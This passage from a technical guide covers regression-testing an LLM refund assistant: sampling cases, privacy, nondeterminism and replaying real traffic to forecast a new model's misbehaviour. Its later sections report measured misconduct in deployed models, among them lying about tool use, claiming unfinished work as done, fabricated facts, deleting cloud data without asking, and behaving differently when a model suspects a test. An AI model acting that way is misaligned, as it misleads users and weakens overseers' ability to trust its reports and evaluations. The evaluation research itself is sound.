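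- A distribution record holds the pre-state once, together with the results of many runs of the baseline from that pre-state. It shows how often the assistant gives each answer.

A replayable record is usually enough for ordinary software, because a carved test (*s*, *m*(*s*)) relies on each pre-state *s* having only one result. When *m* is a language model, the same pre-state leads to a probability distribution over possible results. A faithful observation has to describe that distribution, and one recorded output is only a single sample from it.

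### What one draw misses

Suppose a customer writes that her new kettle works but the lid "doesn't sit right". The refund policy covers faulty goods, and it is debatable whether the lid counts as a fault. The assistant approves the refund in 90 per cent of runs from this pre-state and refuses it in the rest.

A single recording has a one in ten chance of storing the refusal. If it does, the test will fail on nine out of ten later runs, although nothing has changed. Across both kinds of recording, the chance that one recorded run and one later run disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The test can also miss a real change. If the recorded answer is "approve" and a new version approves only 60 per cent of the time, the test will still pass on six runs out of ten.

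With 20 recordings, the shop can estimate the approval rate. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate *p*, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 percentage points. This is enough to distinguish an assistant that nearly always approves from one that tosses a coin, but it could easily miss a fall from 90 to 85 per cent. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Twenty identical answers don't prove that the answer never varies, either. An assistant that approves 90 per cent of the time will approve 20 times in a row about 12 per cent of the time.

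Production supplies only one of these 20 results, because the customer asked once. The shop has to generate the others by replaying the case on the baseline before the supplier retires the model, so it needs a replayable record first. OpenAI's interface used to let a developer request several replies at once, but OpenAI notes that newer models don't support this setting, so 20 runs now take 20 separate requests. The shop should keep the original result separate from the rest, since it is the only one a customer received.

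Repeated runs are expensive, and some questions don't need them. Williams and colleagues mostly worked with ChatGPT conversations, cutting each one off after a user's message and having an unreleased model write the next reply. One reply per conversation was enough because they wanted to know how often the model would misbehave across all traffic. Similarly, running 500 different refund requests once each would give the shop's overall approval rate to within a percentage point or two. But a regression test usually has to show which requests the assistant now treats differently, and single runs would not show that. It seems best to run many cases once and save repeated runs for those where the decision is close or a mistake would be serious.

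### Which cases to record

A uniform sample, in which every request has the same chance of selection, is the natural starting point because it reflects what customers ask. The team still has to decide whether to sample messages or whole conversations. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages, each with the conversation that led up to it, so a conversation with 20 user messages was 20 times as likely to supply a case as a conversation with one. A shop that wants to give each customer equal weight might sample conversations instead.

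A long recording period covers seasonal changes, such as the rush of returns after Christmas, whereas a recent one is closer to the traffic the next version will receive. Williams and colleagues chose a long period and later suspected that recent traffic would have given better predictions. In their study, predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent traffic.

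Uniform samples are poor at finding rare behaviour. If something happens in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 10,000. As a rule of thumb, a team that wants a 95 per cent chance of recording a behaviour needs three times as many conversations as the average gap between occurrences, or about 30,000 in this case.

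People may not notice a behaviour that appears only once. For an audit of about 700,000 replies from real use, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of missing any of them. Under these conditions, the rarest behaviour they could count on finding occurred in about 0.003 per cent of replies, or one in 35,000. The rule of thumb would have given one in 230,000.

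A behaviour can be rare for two reasons, and each requires different recordings. The assistant may always miscalculate refunds on gift vouchers, but only one customer in 10,000 has used one. Running an ordinary kettle case thousands of times would never expose this error, so the shop needs more varied cases. Or the assistant may drop a digit from the amount at random, once in 10,000 runs, whatever the customer bought. Repeated runs of a few cases would then expose the error as well as a large sample of different cases would.

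For the vouchers, the shop can use a stratified sample, including more of the cases that matter and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 2 per cent of requests involve vouchers. A uniform sample of 500 would contain about 10 of them. The shop instead records 100 voucher requests and 400 others, and finds mistakes in 30 of the first group and 4 of the second. The raw error rate of 6.8 per cent (34 out of 500) greatly overstates the problem. Weighting each group by its share of real traffic gives 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6 per cent. The shop can later use the same groups as slices when it has to decide whether a difference is a regression. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for very rare failures too, but add that it won't help with a risk from a new ability of the model if nothing in the old conversations calls on that ability.

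Cases from past incidents belong in the suite, since the shop will want to know if a mistake it has already apologised for comes back. But they make later versions look better than they are. Suppose the assistant underpays a certain kind of claim in one run out of ten, and the team adds a case to the suite because the claim was underpaid. A single replay on the unchanged assistant has a nine in ten chance of passing, and the team may then believe it has fixed something.

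There is some evidence that such cases are also a poor guide to overall rates. OpenAI keeps a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these difficult prompts and their uniform samples predicted whether a new model would produce more or less of nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 instances. The uniform samples predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the prompts, so they gave no prediction. Although 13 instances is a small sample, the difference is large.

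Removing duplicates saves money but can distort the sample. If 300 customers in a sample of 1,000 ask when their refund will arrive, the shop can keep a few of the requests and store the count with them. It needs the count because a fault in that answer would affect nearly a third of its customers. Near-duplicates need more care, since "delivered 29 days ago" and "delivered 31 days ago" look almost the same but should lead to opposite decisions.

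### Personal data in recordings

The best recordings for testing contain customers' names, addresses, complaints and anything else they chose to mention. A customer who wrote to get a refund has not clearly agreed to have their message kept permanently as a test case. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, and used the remaining conversations only after a program had removed identifying details. WildChat had stricter consent, because its users explicitly agreed, in return for free access to ChatGPT, that their anonymised conversations could be published.

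Consent protects people, but it also changes the sample. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their figures best describe the traffic left after these exclusions, which also removed every conversation with an attached file, for technical reasons. If the shop's more cautious customers opt out and tend to write different kinds of complaint, the test suite will under-represent those complaints, and the gap won't be visible in the recordings.

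Customers may also ask the shop to delete their data, and the law in many places, including the EU, often requires it to comply. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists logs kept past their authorised retention period as a separate privacy risk. Recordings in test suites are especially likely to be kept too long, because programmers usually keep tests in version control, which preserves every old copy. The shop could instead store the content separately, under its own access controls, and keep only a reference to it in the test file. OpenTelemetry recommends this pattern for sensitive production data, with the reference kept in the trace. When a customer asks for deletion, the shop deletes one stored record and retires the test that refers to it.

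Redaction (removing or replacing personal details) lets the shop keep a case for longer, but it can change the behaviour that the case was meant to record. If a tool replaces the order number in the customer's message but not in the saved look-up result, the two no longer match, and the assistant may reasonably refuse the refund. Blanking out the dates hides whether the customer wrote within 30 days. A placeholder such as "[NAME]" may lead the model to treat the message as a template. It is better to use realistic substitutes, replace each detail the same way everywhere and move all the dates by the same number of days. Before deleting the original, the shop can run both versions 20 times and check that the approval rates are similar, though so few runs will reveal only large changes.

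Encrypted reasoning makes redaction harder still. Anthropic notes that it can contain private information, but a redaction tool cannot read it. The shop also cannot simply edit the messages around it, because on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the server returns an error unless each block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. A developer can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead, but then the model answers without its earlier reasoning. It is probably cleanest to redact the customer's request and the order data first, then run the baseline again from its first call, so that the new reasoning matches the redacted text. The recording then accurately shows how the assistant handles a realistic invented customer, but the shop has to rely on its comparison of the two versions to connect that with what happened to the real one.

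## Why repeated runs differ, and where exact matching fails

The customer whose kettle lid "doesn't sit right" may get a refund in one run and a refusal in another, even though both runs start from the same pre-state. Much of this variation comes from sampling, in which the software draws each token at random. The shop can remove this source of variation by fixing the random seed, or by setting the temperature to zero so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Its tests may still not be repeatable, because the scores themselves can change from one run to the next.

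### Rounding and other customers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which a program adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 1,000 and 4, rounds the result to 1,000, adds another 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token. Programs called kernels do this on graphics chips (GPUs), and the fastest way for a kernel to divide up a sum depends on how much other work the chip has. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch. If the shop's request shares a batch with 3 others, the kernel may add its numbers in a different order than if it shares one with 60. The different order can slightly change the scores for possible next words, which usually doesn't affect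 the output. But if "covers" and "includes" have almost equal scores, the change can affect which word the model picks, and the rest of the message then continues from that word.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identified batching as the main cause of variation at temperature zero. This contradicted a common explanation, that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. When the lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical each time. But when it calculated one row of a product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the two results differed. A server's output may therefore be fully predictable from all the requests it is handling, but the shop knows only its own requests.

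The lab then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Servers often save time by keeping the calculations for text they have recently processed, such as the shop's system prompt, and by splitting long prompts into pieces. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that these shortcuts, like changes in batch size, regroup the sums. A request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on whether the server has just processed the same prompt.

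### Experts, hardware and context

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router chooses a few of many sub-networks, the "experts", to process each token. A rounding difference can change a close choice and send a token to a different expert, which makes the numerical difference larger. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so another customer's tokens can displace the shop's. It is unclear how much either effect adds to the variation between runs in practice. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, and its 1,000 answers became identical once Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the sums, so routing can at most have amplified the rounding differences in that experiment.

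Rounding can make repeated runs differ because most servers store a model's numbers in formats with few digits. A common one, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, with bfloat16 and greedy decoding, responses can change with the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version. The effect was largest in models that reason before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

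*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities instead of text on several types of GPU. The probabilities varied negligibly when they were near 0 or 1, and significantly when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8. Hardware should therefore have little effect when one next token is much more likely than the others, and more effect when several are about equally likely.

Changes in context can look like run-to-run variation to a tester. If the assistant reads today's date or searches the web for courier delays, two runs an hour apart may differ because their pre-state changed. The shop can separate the two causes by replaying one saved pre-state several times, with the date and search results frozen. Any differences that remain come from the model and its server.

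### Temperature zero may not be zero

Like Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at least one GPT-5 model rejects a custom temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an error message saying that the model accepts only the default value of 1. Other software accepts the setting but ignores it, which is harder to notice than an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many suppliers' models, ignores a temperature set for Claude Opus 4.7, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes a similar statement from DeepSeek about its reasoning model.

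Differences between runs can also come from the developer's own tools. Agno, a framework for building AI agents, used to treat a temperature of 0 for Claude as unset, so the model ran at its default of about 1. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) announced the fix in May. Until then, a team could have mistaken ordinary sampling for nondeterminism at temperature zero.

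A team can check how much a system's answers vary by sending the same request repeatedly. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, had models score job candidates at six temperatures from 0 to 1 and measured how often identical calls produced identical scores. It compared these results with how often several hosted models gave the same score again, and estimated that the main hosted model behaved as if its temperature were about 0.85. The estimate assumes that different families of model respond to temperature in similar ways, which the researchers couldn't check.

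Even when temperature zero works, it may be the wrong setting for a test. The shop should test at the temperature its customers get. If the assistant approves the refund for the badly fitting lid 90 per cent of the time at its normal temperature, it will almost always approve it at zero, so the test would almost never show the refusal that one customer in ten receives. *GYROval* (2026) repeats a similar warning from Miller, who gives the example of a true-or-false test where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4.

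### How much the text and the answer vary

Xin and colleagues measured the effect of load by giving two open models 1,319 school maths problems, first 8 at a time, then 64, then all at once. They used greedy decoding and changed nothing else. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. The table shows how often at least one run differed from the others.

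| Model and task | Runs | Questions where the text differed | Questions where the answer differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, school maths (Xin and colleagues) | 3 | 60% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, school maths (Xin and colleagues) | 3 | 37% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, following directions (Atil and colleagues) | 10 | 54% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, spotting a joke name (Atil and colleagues) | 10 | 100% | 4.8% |
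| GPT-4o, college maths (Atil and colleagues) | 10 | 100% | 50% |

On every task, the answer varied far less between runs than the text did. Atil and colleagues tested models that are now old, but the newer experiment shows the same gap. It also isolates the cause better, because Atil and colleagues could not control the suppliers' servers. When they ran a small model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output did not vary at all.

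Even short answers can change between runs. On college maths questions, GPT-4o got only about 69 per cent right in a typical run, and its answer changed at least once on half of them. Across the whole study, when the prompt included a few worked examples, models that were more accurate on a task also tended to repeat their answers more often. Longer replies tended to be less stable in both answer and wording.

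Overall scores show little of this variation. Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent at all three loads, a difference of about 4 questions, although its answer had changed on 33. *MemCode* (2026) reports that six temperature-zero runs of a memory system built on GPT-4o-mini had totals that differed by at most 13 questions out of 1,540. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) found a success rate close to 96 per cent in each of three runs of GPT-5. Totals this steady are good enough for a team that only wants to know how good the assistant is overall. But a regression suite reports on individual cases, which can flip between pass and fail while the total hardly moves.

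There is also some evidence that setting the temperature to zero does little to make hosted models' outputs repeatable. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated its measurements five times on ten models, nine of which had no temperature control. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature zero, and its results were no more consistent across runs than those of the other models. One model is too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on temperature zero to make a test repeatable.

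### The arithmetic of an exact match

Suppose that each token in a new reply matches the recorded one with probability 0.999, provided that all the tokens before it matched. The chance that a reply of *n* tokens matches in full is

0.999ⁿ

A 500-token answer would match exactly about 61 per cent of the time. The assistant's structured result, with its decision and amount, is perhaps 15 tokens long and would match 98.5 per cent of the time.

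In real replies, the risk varies from token to token. Most tokens have one obvious candidate, but a few are near-ties, like the choice between Queens and New York City. The overall effect can still be larger than in this example. The most common of the 80 texts about Feynman appeared only 78 times, so a snapshot test that had saved it would have failed on 92 per cent of runs. Over 1,000 tokens, that corresponds to an average match probability of about 0.997 per token.

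A small false-alarm rate also grows quickly in a large suite. If each of 200 tests fails falsely 1 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

So 87 per cent of runs would report a failure when nothing had changed. Reducing this to 5 per cent would require each test to fail falsely no more than about once in 3,900 runs. The failures may not be independent, because tests that run together are affected by the same server load. There would then be more runs with no false alarms, and more in which several tests fail at once.

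Ordinary snapshot tests use placeholders for dates and identifiers that change between runs. Placeholders don't help when the AI system rewords a sentence, because nobody knows in advance which words will change.

### Making the model repeat itself

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by writing kernels that add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

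Two widely used open-source model servers, SGLang and vLLM, soon added deterministic modes based on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version the same month. These modes can greatly slow a busy server. In one example in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower kernels and cuts the server's output by 56 per cent.

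Newer methods make inference deterministic with less slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from servers switching between kernels as the load changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control the choice of kernel. It took 4 to 17 per cent longer per token than a normal server, whereas the built-in deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, so that the ordinary kernels always do their sums in the same way.

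A deterministic mode may not remove all variation between runs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same prompt and sampling state always produce the same scores, down to the last bit, on a given model and setup. They tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM under changes in batching, prompt splitting and caching. Three of the four configurations they tried passed every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches on Gemma 3 4B. They compared scores, not text, so some of these mismatches would never change a word, but a team should still check the mode on its own model before relying on it.

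Inference can be deterministic at temperatures above zero. If the model's scores repeat exactly, a fixed random seed makes the draws repeat too. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 sampled answers at temperature 1 in different batches, and every one came out the same. A company that runs its own model could therefore keep its normal temperature and still have repeatable tests, but one that buys access to a model can do this only if the supplier offers it.

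But with one fixed seed, the lid case might give "approve" on every run, and the shop would never learn about the 10 per cent of refusals. It would need to run the case with many seeds to see them.

### A new version rewrites everything

Run-to-run variation is the difference between outputs of an unchanged system. Output drift is a change over time in the whole distribution of outputs for the same pre-state. Deterministic inference removes run-to-run variation but not drift, because its guarantee holds only for one model on one setup. Even Detent's text can change when an engineer retunes Detent for different traffic without changing the model.

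Suppose the shop runs its own model deterministically and has 200 recorded messages, all of which match exactly on every run. It then installs a new version of the model, which begins its replies with "Thanks for getting in touch", and all 200 tests fail. If the new version also leaves out the delivery charge in one case, the number of failures is still 200, so somebody would have to read all the messages to discover that a customer has lost £3.95. Exact matching of prose is therefore least useful when the model changes, which is when the shop most needs a regression test.

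### Where exact matching is right

Exact matching still works well for values that software acts on and that have one right form. In the kettle case, the test can require the decision to be "approve", the amount to be 37.95, the tool to be `look_up_order` and the order number to be 48213, and can check that every field the payment software needs is present. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, similarly recommends fixed checks for structured output and lists exact matching as an option for tasks that extract facts from a text.

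*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a company doesn't need every model call in a business process to repeat exactly, so long as the variation doesn't affect the official state of the process. For the shop, that state includes the payment and the order record, but not the wording of the apology.

The test should compare parsed values rather than the raw text. For example, 37.95 and 37.950 are the same amount, and the order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning. Atil and colleagues likewise treated "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" as the same answer. They warn that their program for extracting answers contains many hand-written rules, so a team should check that an apparent change isn't a parser mistake.

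Exact matching suits only some numbers. The refund amount follows from the order record and the returns policy, so any difference matters. But if the assistant also rated how suspicious each claim looked from 0 to 100, a change from 31 to 34 would probably mean nothing. In *AgentFairBench*, the main hosted model gave a different score on about two thirds of repeated identical calls.

A close decision, such as the one about the badly fitting lid, still makes an exact test flaky, meaning it sometimes fails even though nothing has changed. But these failures are more informative than those caused by a reworded apology, because they show that two customers with the same complaint can get different decisions.

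### Testing the code around the model

Much of the refund assistant is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, calls the model, reads the reply and passes the amount to the payment software. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that established methods such as unit and interface tests still suit the code surrounding a model. The shop can run these tests by saving the model's replies and feeding them to the code instead of calling the model.

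For the kettle, the test would supply the stored order record and two stored replies, one with the tool call and one with the decision and the message. It could then require the code to call `pay_refund` exactly once, for the right customer and with the amount 37.95. Nothing in the test is random, so exact matching is appropriate and any failure points to the code. The test also runs in a fraction of a second and costs nothing in model fees.

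Stored replies are especially useful for rare problems that a live model won't produce on demand. The shop can save or write a reply that breaks off in the middle of the JSON, one that gives the amount as "£37.95" instead of a number, and one that approves a refund without looking up the order. For each, the test can check that the code pays nothing and passes the request to a person.

Tests that use stored replies don't check how the model behaves now. Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small model that answered questions from documents, and the number of test cases it passed fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Tests with stored replies would all have passed, because the replies came from before the change. They can also pass when a new model returns its results in a format that the code can't read, since the stored replies still have the old format.

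The test can reduce the first of these risks by also comparing the request that the code would have sent. With the date and the retrieved policy frozen, the same code should assemble exactly the same prompt. If somebody edits the system prompt, or a programming mistake drops the returns policy from it, the comparison fails. The team can't tell from the failure whether the new prompt is better or worse, but they know to run the live model again before releasing the change.

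## Replaying recorded cases on a new version

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund assistant to a newer model. It can take a recorded conversation, keep everything up to and including one of the customer's messages, and delete the rest. The new model (the candidate) then writes its own reply, and a grader checks it for particular faults, such as a refund that leaves out the delivery charge. The shop deletes the later messages because the customer wrote them in response to the old reply, and they might not fit the new one. For example, thanking the assistant for a refund would make no sense if the candidate had refused it.

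OpenAI does this with large samples of real traffic before it releases a model, and calls it Deployment Simulation. The method keeps the recorded pre-state, as a carved test does, but compares rates instead of texts. Let *g*(*y*) be 1 if a reply *y* has the fault and 0 if it doesn't. Over *n* recorded pre-states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the fault rate of version *m* is

*r*(*m*) = (*g*(*m*(*s*₁)) + … + *g*(*m*(*s*ₙ))) / *n*

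and the shop compares *r*(*m*′) with *r*(*m*). If the current assistant leaves out the delivery charge in 4 of 500 replayed cases and the candidate does so in 20, the candidate is worse, however it words its apologies. Somebody should still look at which cases failed, because individual cases can flip while the rate stays the same.

In a long conversation, the candidate also has to continue from replies it didn't write. A replay that starts from the customer's third message won't show that the candidate would have asked for a photo of the kettle in its first message. Williams and colleagues, who developed OpenAI's method, tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. An assistant that gathers information over many turns might still need longer simulations.

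### How well OpenAI's forecasts did

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of the reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The same model graded the replies and, after each release, labelled real conversations, so the researchers could check their forecasts against what happened.

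The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they had the model answer conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and finalised their forecasts before looking at the results from real use.

The forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 6.7 or 15. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are always hundreds of times as common as others, so even a forecast that nothing would change would probably correlate well.

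Predicting which way a rate will move is harder. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. In a comparison with OpenAI's difficult prompts on harmful content, the simulation got the direction right for 12 of 13 such changes, against 7 using the prompts. With small changes included, its lead narrowed to 20 against 16 out of 27.

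Williams and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the simulated replies. They knew of one that had appeared with GPT-5.1, which they call calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had run a search. Their automated audit, run in hindsight, would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single example, and the behaviour is fairly common. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

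### Assuming that nothing changes

A much simpler way to forecast a new model's behaviour is to assume that it will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this method for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of incidents that later occurred. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have supported the hypothesis).

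Five of the behaviours show how mixed the results were. The rates are incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

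The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. Assuming no change in calculator hacking would have been off by a factor of about three. In the overall score, the gain on lying about tools and the loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

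They argue in partial defence that many rates barely changed between the two models, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. The simulation's forecast was closer than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. This is a fair explanation of the result, but it doesn't help much with a release decision, because nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, so a team that uses the simulation has to rely on all 20 forecasts.

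The comparison with difficult prompts is also weaker than the 12 out of 13 suggests. When Williams and colleagues used those prompts to forecast GPT-5.4's actual rates, the simulation was better on 6 of 9 behaviours. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The simulation still came out ahead (p = 0.047), but they say this result should not count as confirming a hypothesis fixed in advance.

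### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will receive. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Write *r*(5.4) for the actual rate of some behaviour in GPT-5.4's deployment, and *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. Then

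*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = (*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)) × (*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4))

The left-hand bracket compares a replay with real use for the same model and period. If its value isn't 1, the replay environment caused the difference, which Williams and colleagues call environment fidelity error. The right-hand bracket compares two replays of the same model on different conversations. It measures prefix fidelity error, where the prefix is the part of the conversation that the replay keeps. The two errors can cancel out, so a forecast can be right by luck, for example if the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it.

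The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the candidate through different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, since a web search in a replay may return different results than it would have for the user.

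This is better than the reverse, because engineers can improve an environment but cannot obtain next month's conversations. However, improvement has been slow to appear in the measurements. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (a safety report published with the model) gives a median environment error of 1.5 for GPT-5.5, and several of the gaps were too large to be noise. OpenAI had also changed its software so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

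The shop can measure its environment error by replaying last week's requests on the current assistant. If the assistant refused 8 per cent of them last week but refuses 15 per cent in the replay, something is wrong with the replay, perhaps an out-of-date returns policy. Wachter and colleagues ran the same check when they replayed ProDJ's tests on unchanged code.

It is also safer to compare the candidate's replay with a replay of the current version than with the original records. Any fault in the replay then affects both versions, and much of its effect may cancel out. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 in this way. The effects won't always cancel out, since a missing tool does more harm to a model that would have used it often.

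A shop that compared production refusal rates before and after an upgrade could easily blame the new model for a change in what customers were asking. Replaying both versions on the same requests also avoids this mistake. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Not all of this variation came from users, because OpenAI was also changing system prompts during these periods.

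### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real customers. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 by comparing real conversations, replayed ones and purpose-built tests.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call, asked directly, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
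| The model's reasoning says that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning discusses how it is being graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The purpose-built tests were easy to spot because they contained things like exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called `solution.py`. Replayed conversations mostly lack these cues because real users wrote them.

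The newest results, from coding agents, are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 tasks that the company's staff had given its coding assistant, Codex. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the last figure is only a rough baseline.

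This complicates the replay's main finding. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and Sol received 73. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have been more careful because it suspected a test. OpenAI therefore excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed such suspicion, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better, but the exclusion only catches suspicion that appears in the written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than Sol's does.

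### Replaying other people's conversations

Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's private traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection on each of three models. These forecasts were less accurate than those from OpenAI's own recent traffic, but 63.9 per cent of the time they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

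*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five models and found that 95 per cent of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to tell common misbehaviour from rare, because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, but far too rough to detect a rate that has doubled. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, although people had written the conversations long before that behaviour existed.

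The predictions were worst for agent-related behaviour, such as lying about tools or finished work, where the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains little that would provoke such behaviour. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Auditors usually can't read a model's raw reasoning, so Williams and colleagues also tried hiding it from the grader. The average error for the misalignment categories then rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

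### When an agent leaves the recorded path

Replaying a chat needs only the text, but replaying an agent also needs results from its tools, because the agent acts on them. When the candidate refund assistant calls `look_up_order("48213")` during a replay, the test can return the recorded result if the original run made exactly the same call. For any other call, the recording may contain nothing useful.

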